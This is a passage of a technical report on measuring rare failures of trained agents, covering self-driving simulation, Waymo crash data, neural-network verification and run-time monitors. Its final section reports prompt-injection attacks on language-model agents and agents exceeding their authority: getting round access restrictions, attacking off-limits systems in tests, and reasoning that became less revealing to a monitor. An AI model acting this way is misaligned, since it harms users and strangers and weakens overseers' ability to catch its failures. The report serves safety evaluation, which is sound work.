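Stop signs present a similar problem. Sisask and colleagues did not penalise agents for driving past them, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. In a separate test, they set two vehicles on course to meet at a junction and then hid the line marking where one of them had to give way. The vehicles behaved differently in only one of 63 cases, so the agents had apparently learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. There were no collisions,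 but a human driver who expects the other car to give way might not brake in time.

Even a difference in how the vehicle responds to its controls can stop an agent from working in a new environment. Early versions of the Tartu agents steered too much or too little in CARLA and made little progress. Sisask and colleagues solved this by varying the strength of the steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training, without giving the agent the setting. This technique, called domain randomisation, widens the range of conditions in which an agent trains, but it doesn't help with conditions outside that range.

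The study is an imperfect test of Gigaflow's results. Its networks had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and trained on 57 or 630 years of driving instead of 9,500. Gigaflow's agents had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, which gave them an advantage on CARLA's routes. The benchmarks do not test the claim of 3 million kilometres between incidents. But the study does show that many modelling choices can change a failure rate, and most of them became visible only when the agents ran outside the simulator in which they had trained.

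Sisask and colleagues consider their agents' collision rate too high for real use. Their simulator also gave each agent the exact positions of nearby objects, while a real car has to infer those positions from imperfect sensors. Gigaflow also largely leaves out perception. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), Rowe, Girgis and colleagues trained agents on simplified camera images and then adapted the network's image-processing part to real images. Their best agent completed on average only half of each route in a photorealistic simulator.

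### Trials on real machines

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that nobody can make claims about their agents in the physical world until the agents have been transferred to it. They cite earlier work on vehicles, walking robots and racing drones for suitable techniques. The claim that a trained controller works on real hardware is much weaker than the claim that it rarely fails. A drone that completes 25 flights without a crash could still have a crash rate of 11%, by the same calculation that gives the figure of 30 million hours for the shuttle.

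Lechner and colleagues' robot completed seven scenarios after ordinary training, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 35%, and it completed fewer after adversarial training. Such trials can expose a controller that doesn't work outside the simulator, but they are far too short to confirm a low failure rate found in simulation.

### The record of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis provide much more evidence. Waymo publishes the crash rates of its vehicles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and estimates for human drivers in the same areas. By March 2026, its vehicles had driven 220.6 million miles there with nobody at the wheel. The table includes every crash that involved a Waymo vehicle, regardless of fault. The crash counts are calculated from the published rates, and the intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

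| Severity | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | 95% confidence interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 66 | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.38 | 1.68 |
| Any reported injury | 156 | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.83 | 3.91 |

Waymo's record has since grown to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports reductions of 95% in crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% in all injury crashes. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

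The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. In the March data, Waymo's vehicles were in 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions; human drivers would have had about 340. For rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, the numbers were 73 and 139. An earlier journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers. Its confidence interval for one of the reductions in junction crashes was 76% to 98%.

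The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rates. Waymo uses police reports from the same counties, gives more weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Auto.cz notes that the data exclude motorways, include almost no driving in snow and are not matched for time of day. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports the criticism that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works.

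An outside study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Clubic adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

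At the shuttle's assumed speed of 20 kilometres an hour, 220.6 million miles would take nearly 18 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time is a rate of 1.7 per 10 million hours, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 5. Real driving can therefore support a claim close to 10⁻⁷ per hour for the most serious crashes, without a simulator. The rate for all injury crashes is about 50 times higher. Clubic reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to analyse deaths separately. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that a vehicle matches the American death rate.

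The fleet's record also shows that comparing simulated and real incidents can be misleading. US rules require Waymo to report any physical contact, and Infobae counts 797 such crashes in six months. The fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so that is roughly one crash every 200,000 kilometres. Gigaflow's agents went 15 times as far between incidents, but in a simulation where no human drivers ran into them.

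Waymo's figures reflect the combined effect of its sensors, maps, software and choice of streets, and do not show how much reinforcement learning or adversarial training contributed. They also include miles driven as far back as 2019, so they probably cover many versions of the software.

Some companies say they use self-play. PlusAI (2026), which develops driving software for lorries, trains its planner this way, but a separate safety layer checks each path for collisions before the vehicle follows it. A low crash rate for these lorries would therefore be evidence about the planner and the safety layer together, not the planner alone.

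## Adding proofs and run-time monitors to a trained agent

After the wet-road repair, the shuttle still has 6 collisions per 100,000 hours, 600 times its target rate. More adversarial training can remove only the failures that a search has found. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler system that watches the agent and takes over when a safety limit is near, so it may prevent a collision even if nobody foresaw the agent's mistake.

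### Proving a single decision

Researchers often test proof methods on ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that no turn is needed. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation from a model of the two aircraft, rather than by trial and error, and stored it in a table. The table is more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement of about 3 megabytes, made up of 45 neural networks that approximate the table.

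*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove properties of these networks, for example that the system advises a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A tester could check this for thousands of distances and speeds, but a proof covers every value in the stated ranges.

Such programs calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 2. One neuron outputs max(0, x), another outputs max(0, x − 1), and the network's output y is the first minus the second. We want to prove that y is never negative. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation puts y between −1 and 2, which doesn't rule out negative values. The program then splits the range of x at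 1. In the lower half, the second neuron outputs 0, so y equals the first neuron's output, which is never negative. In the upper half, the first neuron outputs at least 1 and the second at most 1, so y is again at least 0.

Every split creates two smaller problems, so the work can double with each neuron. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons, yet the first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, the organisers of the competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) allowed about two minutes per property. The table shows the range of networks in that competition.

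| Network | Adjustable weights | What a proof would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | all states within set limits, described by two to six numbers |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | one piece of advice, over ranges of five measurements |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | tiny camera movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre |
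| VGGNet16, image recognition | 138 million | small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier, thousands of times larger than the networks used for control. Its inclusion doesn't mean that any program proved all the properties set for it.

The verification programs also produce errors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track without a wrong answer, but three of the other six programs gave 55, 5 and 2 answers that were wrong or lacked the required evidence. The program with 55 relies partly on sampling and is not claimed to produce proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A developer who relies on a proof therefore has to check both the program that produced it and the hardware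 the network will run on.

### From one decision to a whole flight

A sensible decision at every step does not guarantee a safe flight, because the aircraft takes time to turn and the system may change its advice a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an early version of the networks prevents collisions over a whole encounter. They defined a collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally at the same height.

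They worked backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether the system would have given the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier situation fits, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the steps lead back to two aircraft still out of range of each other, the system can allow a collision. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid.

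Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. They still usually found a collision within a minute, and it also occurred when they replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back into that path.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for aircraft flying between about 1,100 and 1,300 kilometres an hour, near the top of the permitted range. The proof took 32 minutes and applies only to the rounded system. It would apply in service if developers included the rounding there too, and Bak and Tran suggest this could help with certification. The method must run the network on every relevant grid point. This is practical for a handful of measurements, but a laser scanner with 100 readings, each rounded to one of ten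 values, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

Random testing would have been a poor substitute. When both aircraft were at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters included an average of 17 collisions. When their heights were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. Bak and Tran drew these encounters evenly from the whole permitted range, so the figures do not estimate failure rates in real traffic.

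*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved safety over whole encounters for two simpler, invented systems modelled on early versions of the real designs. The problems used to test verification programs are still small in 2026. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compare four programs on 12 problems in which a network controls a moving system. In the problem closest to the shuttle, a car follows another that suddenly slows down, and the programs must check that the gap stays safe for 5 seconds, or 50 decisions. The starting speeds may vary by only 0.2 metres per second. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and roughly 1,800 weights, while the network that drove every vehicle in Gigaflow has six million.

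Most of these programs calculate a set that contains every possible state after the first step, then use it to calculate the set for the next step. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess can grow until the set includes collisions that cannot happen. A one-minute shuttle episode has 600 decisions, and the proof would also need equations for the behaviour of everyone on the street. The designers could still prove something narrower, such as that the agent always brakes when the scanner reports an object within a certain distance, but this would not help a cyclist whom the scanner has missed.

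### Guarantees against measurement errors

Some methods build the proof into the training. Adversarial training uses the worst measurement error that an adversary can find, whereas certified training uses a bound on the effect of every permitted error. Suppose an agent picks the action with the higher score, and scores braking at 8 and driving on at 5. A calculation that allows for every permitted error puts braking between 6 and 10 and driving on between 4 and 7. Because the ranges overlap, the agent might drive on, so certified training adds a penalty for the overlap. If training narrows the ranges to 7–9 and 4–6, no permitted error can change the decision, although this does not prove that braking was the right decision.

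A guarantee for each decision also says little about an episode if a few decisions fail the check. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the result of the whole episode. Their agent adds random noise to every observation before choosing an action. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An attacker may add errors of its own at any step and adapt them to everything that has happened so far, as long as

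√(sum of all squared errors in the episode) ≤ B

If the agent, with its noise, fails with probability at most p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it fails with probability at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The bound is the best possible without further assumptions, because Kumar and colleagues constructed a case that reaches it.

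| Failure rate per episode without an attack | Guaranteed limit if B = σ | Guaranteed limit if B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 1 in a million (the repaired shuttle) | 1 in 11,500 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 in 600 million (the target) | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 22,000 |

Under an attack with B = σ, even an agent that met the target in ordinary driving could fail about 270 times as often as the target allows. B is a budget for the whole episode, so an attacker who spreads it evenly over the shuttle's 600 steps can shift each observation by only 4% of σ. The researchers found that the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful in long games, probably for this reason.

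To cover larger errors, the designers must add more noise, and the agent must always drive with it. A guarantee against a total error of 1 metre with B = σ would require adding random errors of typically about a metre to every distance reading, which would make it hard to pass a parked van at a normal speed. The guarantee also depends on p, which the testers have to measure. The researchers used 10,000 episodes for each estimate. Even if all 10,000 had no failures, the guaranteed limit with B = σ would be about 0.75%.

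The guarantees can still be useful against attackers. In Pong and CartPole, smoothed agents were guaranteed a higher average reward under any permitted attack than unprotected agents earned under one practical attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this approach to other measures of the attacker's budget and also considers attacks on the agent's actions. None of this reduces the shuttle's collisions with people who step out from behind parked vehicles, because small measurement errors don't cause those collisions.

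### How a monitor decides to take over

A monitor needs a backup action that keeps the vehicle safe, such as braking to a stop. At every step, the monitor checks whether the backup would still work after the agent has controlled the vehicle for one more step. If it wouldn't, the monitor takes over immediately.

Suppose the shuttle's monitor checks ten times a second, its brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, and they then slow the vehicle by a m/s every second. At speed v, the monitor has to act when the gap to an obstacle falls to

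0.3 × v + v²/(2a)

At 20 kilometres an hour (5.6 m/s) on a dry road, where a is 6, this distance is 4.2 metres. If the road is wet and a is 3, a monitor that still uses 6 will brake too late, and the vehicle will hit the obstacle at over 12 kilometres an hour. The monitor's decision is reliable only to the extent that its assumptions about grip, brakes and the movement of the obstacle are accurate.

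The monitor also has to detect the obstacle in time. If someone steps out 2 metres ahead of the shuttle, these brakes cannot prevent a collision at 20 kilometres an hour, even if they work perfectly. The monitor would have to limit the shuttle to about 12 kilometres an hour beside parked vehicles, before anyone appears.

A gentler design changes the agent's command only as much as necessary. It calculates a safety margin h, such as the gap minus the stopping distance, and requires

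rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

With k = 1 per second, a 5-metre margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, and a 1-metre margin by at most 1 metre per second. Engineers call h a control barrier function. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this method to an experimental F-16 fighter jet.

Some designs don't require a correct backup controller either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) uses a backup based on the ACAS Xu neural networks, which don't guarantee safety on their own, for groups of simulated F-16s. The backup proposes a complete sequence of commands, which a checker simulates before accepting. If the checker rejects a new sequence, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. The safety claim therefore depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft.

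### A monitor in service

The best-known monitor in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16s in 2014. Flying into the ground was the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents, partly because tight turns can make pilots lose consciousness. When a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The system pulled his aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

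According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the system has been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. It acts only after a human pilot would have reacted, so that it seldom interferes with a mission. This record is strong evidence that a monitor can prevent deaths. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but did not. The system contains no machine learning, and it protected human pilots, who may make different mistakes from a trained agent.

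Flight tests of learned controllers have tended to keep a person ready to take over. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. A monitor was to prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over from both the network and the monitor. The plan limited flights to daylight and required tests of the monitor with a scripted controller as well as with the network.

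### The shuttle with a monitor

The shuttle's designers now add a monitor with its own sensors and brakes. If the monitor fails independently of the agent, the shuttle can meet its target only if the monitor misses at most 1 in 600 of the emergencies the agent causes. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 staged tests without a miss.

The calculation changes if some conditions defeat both systems, which engineers call common-cause failure. Let c be the share of the agent's failures in which the monitor is certain to fail too, and m its miss rate in the rest. The collision rate is then

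agent's rate × [c + (1 − c) × m]

| Share that defeats both, c | Miss rate otherwise, m | Collisions per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| no monitor | no monitor | 600 |
| 0 | 1 in 600 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 6 |
| 1% | 1 in 600 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 |

If 1% of failures defeat both systems, the shuttle has at least six times as many collisions as the target allows, even if the monitor catches every other failure.

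If the 1,800 challenges resembled the agent's real failures, they would easily reveal such a weakness, because with c at 1% the monitor would miss about 18 of them. But a team that stages its tests in daylight, with clean sensors and a dummy in full view, could record no misses. After the wet-road repair, every remaining collision involves poor light and someone hidden behind a vehicle, so a camera-based monitor would have trouble in the same situations as the agent. A thermal camera would help in poor light, but it couldn't detect someone hidden behind a vehicle.

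The designers must also count the harm the monitor causes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one sharp stop in 5,000 makes the car behind run into the shuttle. If the monitor brakes needlessly once an hour, it causes 2 collisions per 10,000 hours, more than three times as many as the repaired agent causes without it. One false stop every 2,000 hours would be enough to cause as many collisions as the target allows in total.

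### What is left for adversarial training to do

With a monitor this good, designers might not need adversarial training. The safety claim would rest on the monitor, and the agent would only have to drive smoothly and arrive on time. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* partly supports this view by calling run-time monitoring the most likely near-term route to certification until engineers can prove properties of neural controllers.

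The objection is right where a simple monitor can be proved safe whatever the agent does. This is most plausible where the hazards are known in advance, as with mountains on a map. On a street, the monitor would have to be too reliable. If designers don't count the agent's own reliability, they must assume that it causes an emergency in every episode. The monitor could then miss only 1 in 600 million emergencies, and demonstrating that by testing would take 1.8 billion test emergencies.

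The agent's failure rate therefore still matters for the shuttle. The wet-road repair cut the number of challenges needed to test the monitor from 18,000 to 1,800.

But that benefit depends on which failures the training removes. Suppose the monitor catches every wet-road emergency but only half of those involving people behind parked vehicles. If the original agent causes 54 wet-road emergencies and 6 involving hidden people per 100,000 hours, 3 collisions remain. Training that removes all the wet-road emergencies doesn't change that number, because the monitor already caught them. The designers would have gained more by letting the adversary attack the agent and monitor together, and training the agent on the situations that defeated both.

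## Language-model agents: measured failure rates after adversarial training

Language models learn to predict text, but developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, and companies let them browse websites, run code, send email and make purchases. In these roles, they are agents in the same sense as the shuttle's, and their mistakes can do damage. Developers also train these models adversarially and publish many of the resulting failure rates in system cards, which are reports on a model's safety test results.

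A failure rate is harder to define for such an agent than for a vehicle. The shuttle's designers can list its streets and record its weather, but a browser agent may encounter hostile text in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents or any web page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this range as "effectively unbounded". Users also find new tasks for agents as the models improve, so past use doesn't reliably predict future use. An agent's failures are also harder to recognise than a collision, because forwarding an email may be right for one user and a data breach for another. Developers often leave that judgement to a second language model, which can also be wrong.

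### Prompt injection and how developers train against it

A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material that the agent reads during a task. For example, a user asks for a summary of new emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. Such attacks work because current models do not perfectly separate instructions from data (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*).

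Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote many simulated conversations in which the Gemini model used tools such as email. Automated attackers then searched for prompt injections that worked. For each success, the researchers produced a response that ignored the injection and completed the user's task. They trained the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning.

In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time. The attacker is rewarded for causing a failure. The defenders are rewarded for resisting and still finishing their original task, so they are not rewarded for refusing everything. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. Anthropic described a similar approach in November 2025, in which its Claude models encounter prompt injections in simulated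 web pages and are rewarded for not complying.

### Success rates before and after

The table compares successive models from each developer. The Anthropic figures are for models without added safeguards.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, email task, strongest attack | new conversations in which one prepared injection works | 99.8% (Gemini 2.0) | 53.6% (Gemini 2.5) |
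| Google, calendar task, same attack | same | 100% | 94.6% |
| OpenAI, internal test | single attempts | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OpenAI, 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan | success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, 1,130 attacks collected by Gray Swan | success within 15 attempts | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Anthropic, coding | single attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
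| Anthropic, browser | single attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% |

The OpenAI rows come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Anthropic rows come from the Claude Opus 5 system card (July 2026). Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems and runs competitions for attackers.

Every figure fell, but adversarial training may not explain the whole change, since each pair of models also differs in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made some attacks easier, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow hostile ones better. If so, the training helped more than the table shows.

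In Google's tests, the measured failure rate depended heavily on the choice of attack. A fixed set of 1,799 attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% against Gemini 2.5. When the attack methods were adapted to Gemini 2.5 itself, one still succeeded 94.6% of the time on the calendar task, which the training had left out. Shi and colleagues write that without this re-test they would have overestimated the model's robustness. They report that attack success fell by an average of about 47% across three attack methods and two tasks. Their figures show that this means 47 percentage points, with individual falls ranging from 5 to 99 points.

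GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on attacks from GPT-Red and failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. In the Gray Swan test that Anthropic ran, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, about 60 times as often. That test used indirect injections, which are hidden in material the agent reads, so the two tests differ in more than the attacker. Still, as with KataGo, a low failure rate against the attacker used in training is weak evidence of how an agent will perform against other attackers.

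The measured failure rate also depends on the collection of attacks. Attacks on Sol succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases in Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test and in 27.0% in OpenAI's, which drew on a larger collection. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra are therefore not directly comparable. Both collections are also fixed, and the attackers behind them had no chance to practise on the new model. Even in Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had learned by attacking earlier models.

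A model can also be robust in one kind of work and weak in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser. Training a model on one tool therefore doesn't justify a claim that it is robust when using another.

Safeguards outside the model sometimes made a larger difference than training. Anthropic's strongest set inspects incoming text for injections and blocks dangerous actions. With these safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Mythos 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Without them, at least one attack succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of those scenarios. In Google's calendar task, adding a warning to the model's instructions cut the attack success rate against the older Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, compared with 94.6% for the adversarially trained model without the warning. Combining the warning with adversarial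 training gave a rate of 6.2%. However, a warning never to reveal private data also hinders users who want to share some.

Developers disagree about whether people or automated systems are better at finding attacks. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human experts consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The GPT-Red result is newer, but OpenAI both built the attacker and ran the comparison, so a cautious tester would use human and automated attackers together.

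### From attempts to a failure rate

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its browser agent followed 1.4% of injections with new safeguards, and commented that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. The next table compares calculations that assume independence with measured results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

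| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% (11 of 129 scenarios) |

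The measured figures are lower because successes cluster in a few scenarios. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The average success rate was 0.54%, which overstates the danger in the other 13 scenarios and understates it in the weak one. The rate there was about 7.5%, so an attacker who found that scenario would need about 13 attempts on average to succeed.

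These rates are not directly comparable with the limits for safety functions. Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.2% for single attempts in the Gray Swan test would fall within the limit for integrity level 2, which allows up to one failure in 100 demands. But engineers can estimate how often traffic will require an emergency brake to act, whereas people attacking a language-model agent can try as often as they like and reuse whatever works.

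Suppose the shuttle's operator uses a language-model agent that reads passengers' messages and can change the vehicles' routes. It reads 1,000 messages an hour, one in 100,000 contains an injection, and 0.2% of injections work. The agent fails once in 50,000 hours, or about every six years. If one person starts sending 100 injections a day, it fails about every five days, even though its weights and the share of injections that work haven't changed.

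The units differ in other ways too. A dangerous failure of a safety function can injure someone, whereas a successful injection may only reveal a password. Testers also select attacks that have worked before, so a typical attack may succeed less often than the tests suggest, though a determined attacker may succeed more often. Anthropic notes that one injection on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. Many agents could then fail at once, which engineers would treat as a common-cause failure.

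The tests are also small. Testers need 30,000 independent attempts without a failure to show that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, the limit for level 4. Anthropic's browser test with full safeguards had no failures in 1,290 attempts, which would support an upper bound of 0.23% on the failure rate if the attempts were independent. If only the 129 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound is 2.3%.

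### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually produces a harmless answer can occasionally produce a harmful one. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small test, then used the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger collection.

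The prediction relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in large samples. Each prompt gets a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. For the highest scores, the method assumes a straight-line relationship:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line.

For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent halves when the prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, 1 prompt in 10,000 has at least a 10⁻² chance, and 1 in 100,000 has at least a 10⁻¹ chance. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no harmful answers, but a product that received 100,000 prompts would, on average, receive one with at least a 10⁻¹ chance of producing a harmful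 answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

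The method's forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, with an average error of 5 percentage points in the forecast probability. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent with real tools.

These forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. Reaching the shuttle's target of one failure in 600 million episodes from a test of 1,000 prompts would mean extending the line 600,000-fold. The method also assumes that the prompts in service resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. Like the shuttle's failure predictor, it can miss dangers too rare to appear in the test. If a dangerous kind of prompt arises once in a million, the ten riskiest prompts in a test of 1,000 will probably show no sign of it.

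Two later papers on rare language-model failures, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use importance sampling instead.

### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to mislead it. It may delete data without asking, or bypass an access restriction because that is the quickest way to finish its task. Training against prompt injection does not directly address this, since there is no hostile text to ignore.

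The published figure closest to a failure rate over an operating distribution comes from OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last step, let the new model continue with simulated tools, and had a monitoring model grade the result. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above, about once per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, about once per 740. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

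With 34 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 2,300 tasks to one in 1,140. If each task took an hour, Astra's rate would be about 6 in 10,000 hours, the same as the shuttle agent's before any repair. However, the two agents cause different kinds of harm, and OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

The monitor judged each case partly from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, so some of the improvement could come from failures the monitor missed.

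Tests designed to provoke such failures give much higher rates. The table shows OpenAI's results for both models, tested without the safeguards it uses in deployment.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harmful outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
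| Attacking an off-limits system during a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI's launch page lists 48% for Sol in the last test instead of 55.4%, which is the figure at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match this test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. It also cautions that a rate of zero in one test does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

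An outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports that caution. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly prohibited it. The prohibition made attacks much rarer, but 0.4% is still far too high for an action that could harm strangers.

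OpenAI's system card adds that AISI examined Astra's written reasoning in a subset of runs where attacks outside the task were more likely. The reasoning addressed the limits of the task in all of these runs, but Astra often went on to attack targets on the simulated internet.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also reports unprompted failures. The company's internal monitoring caught attempts to get around network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic's summary of these incidents gives no rate.

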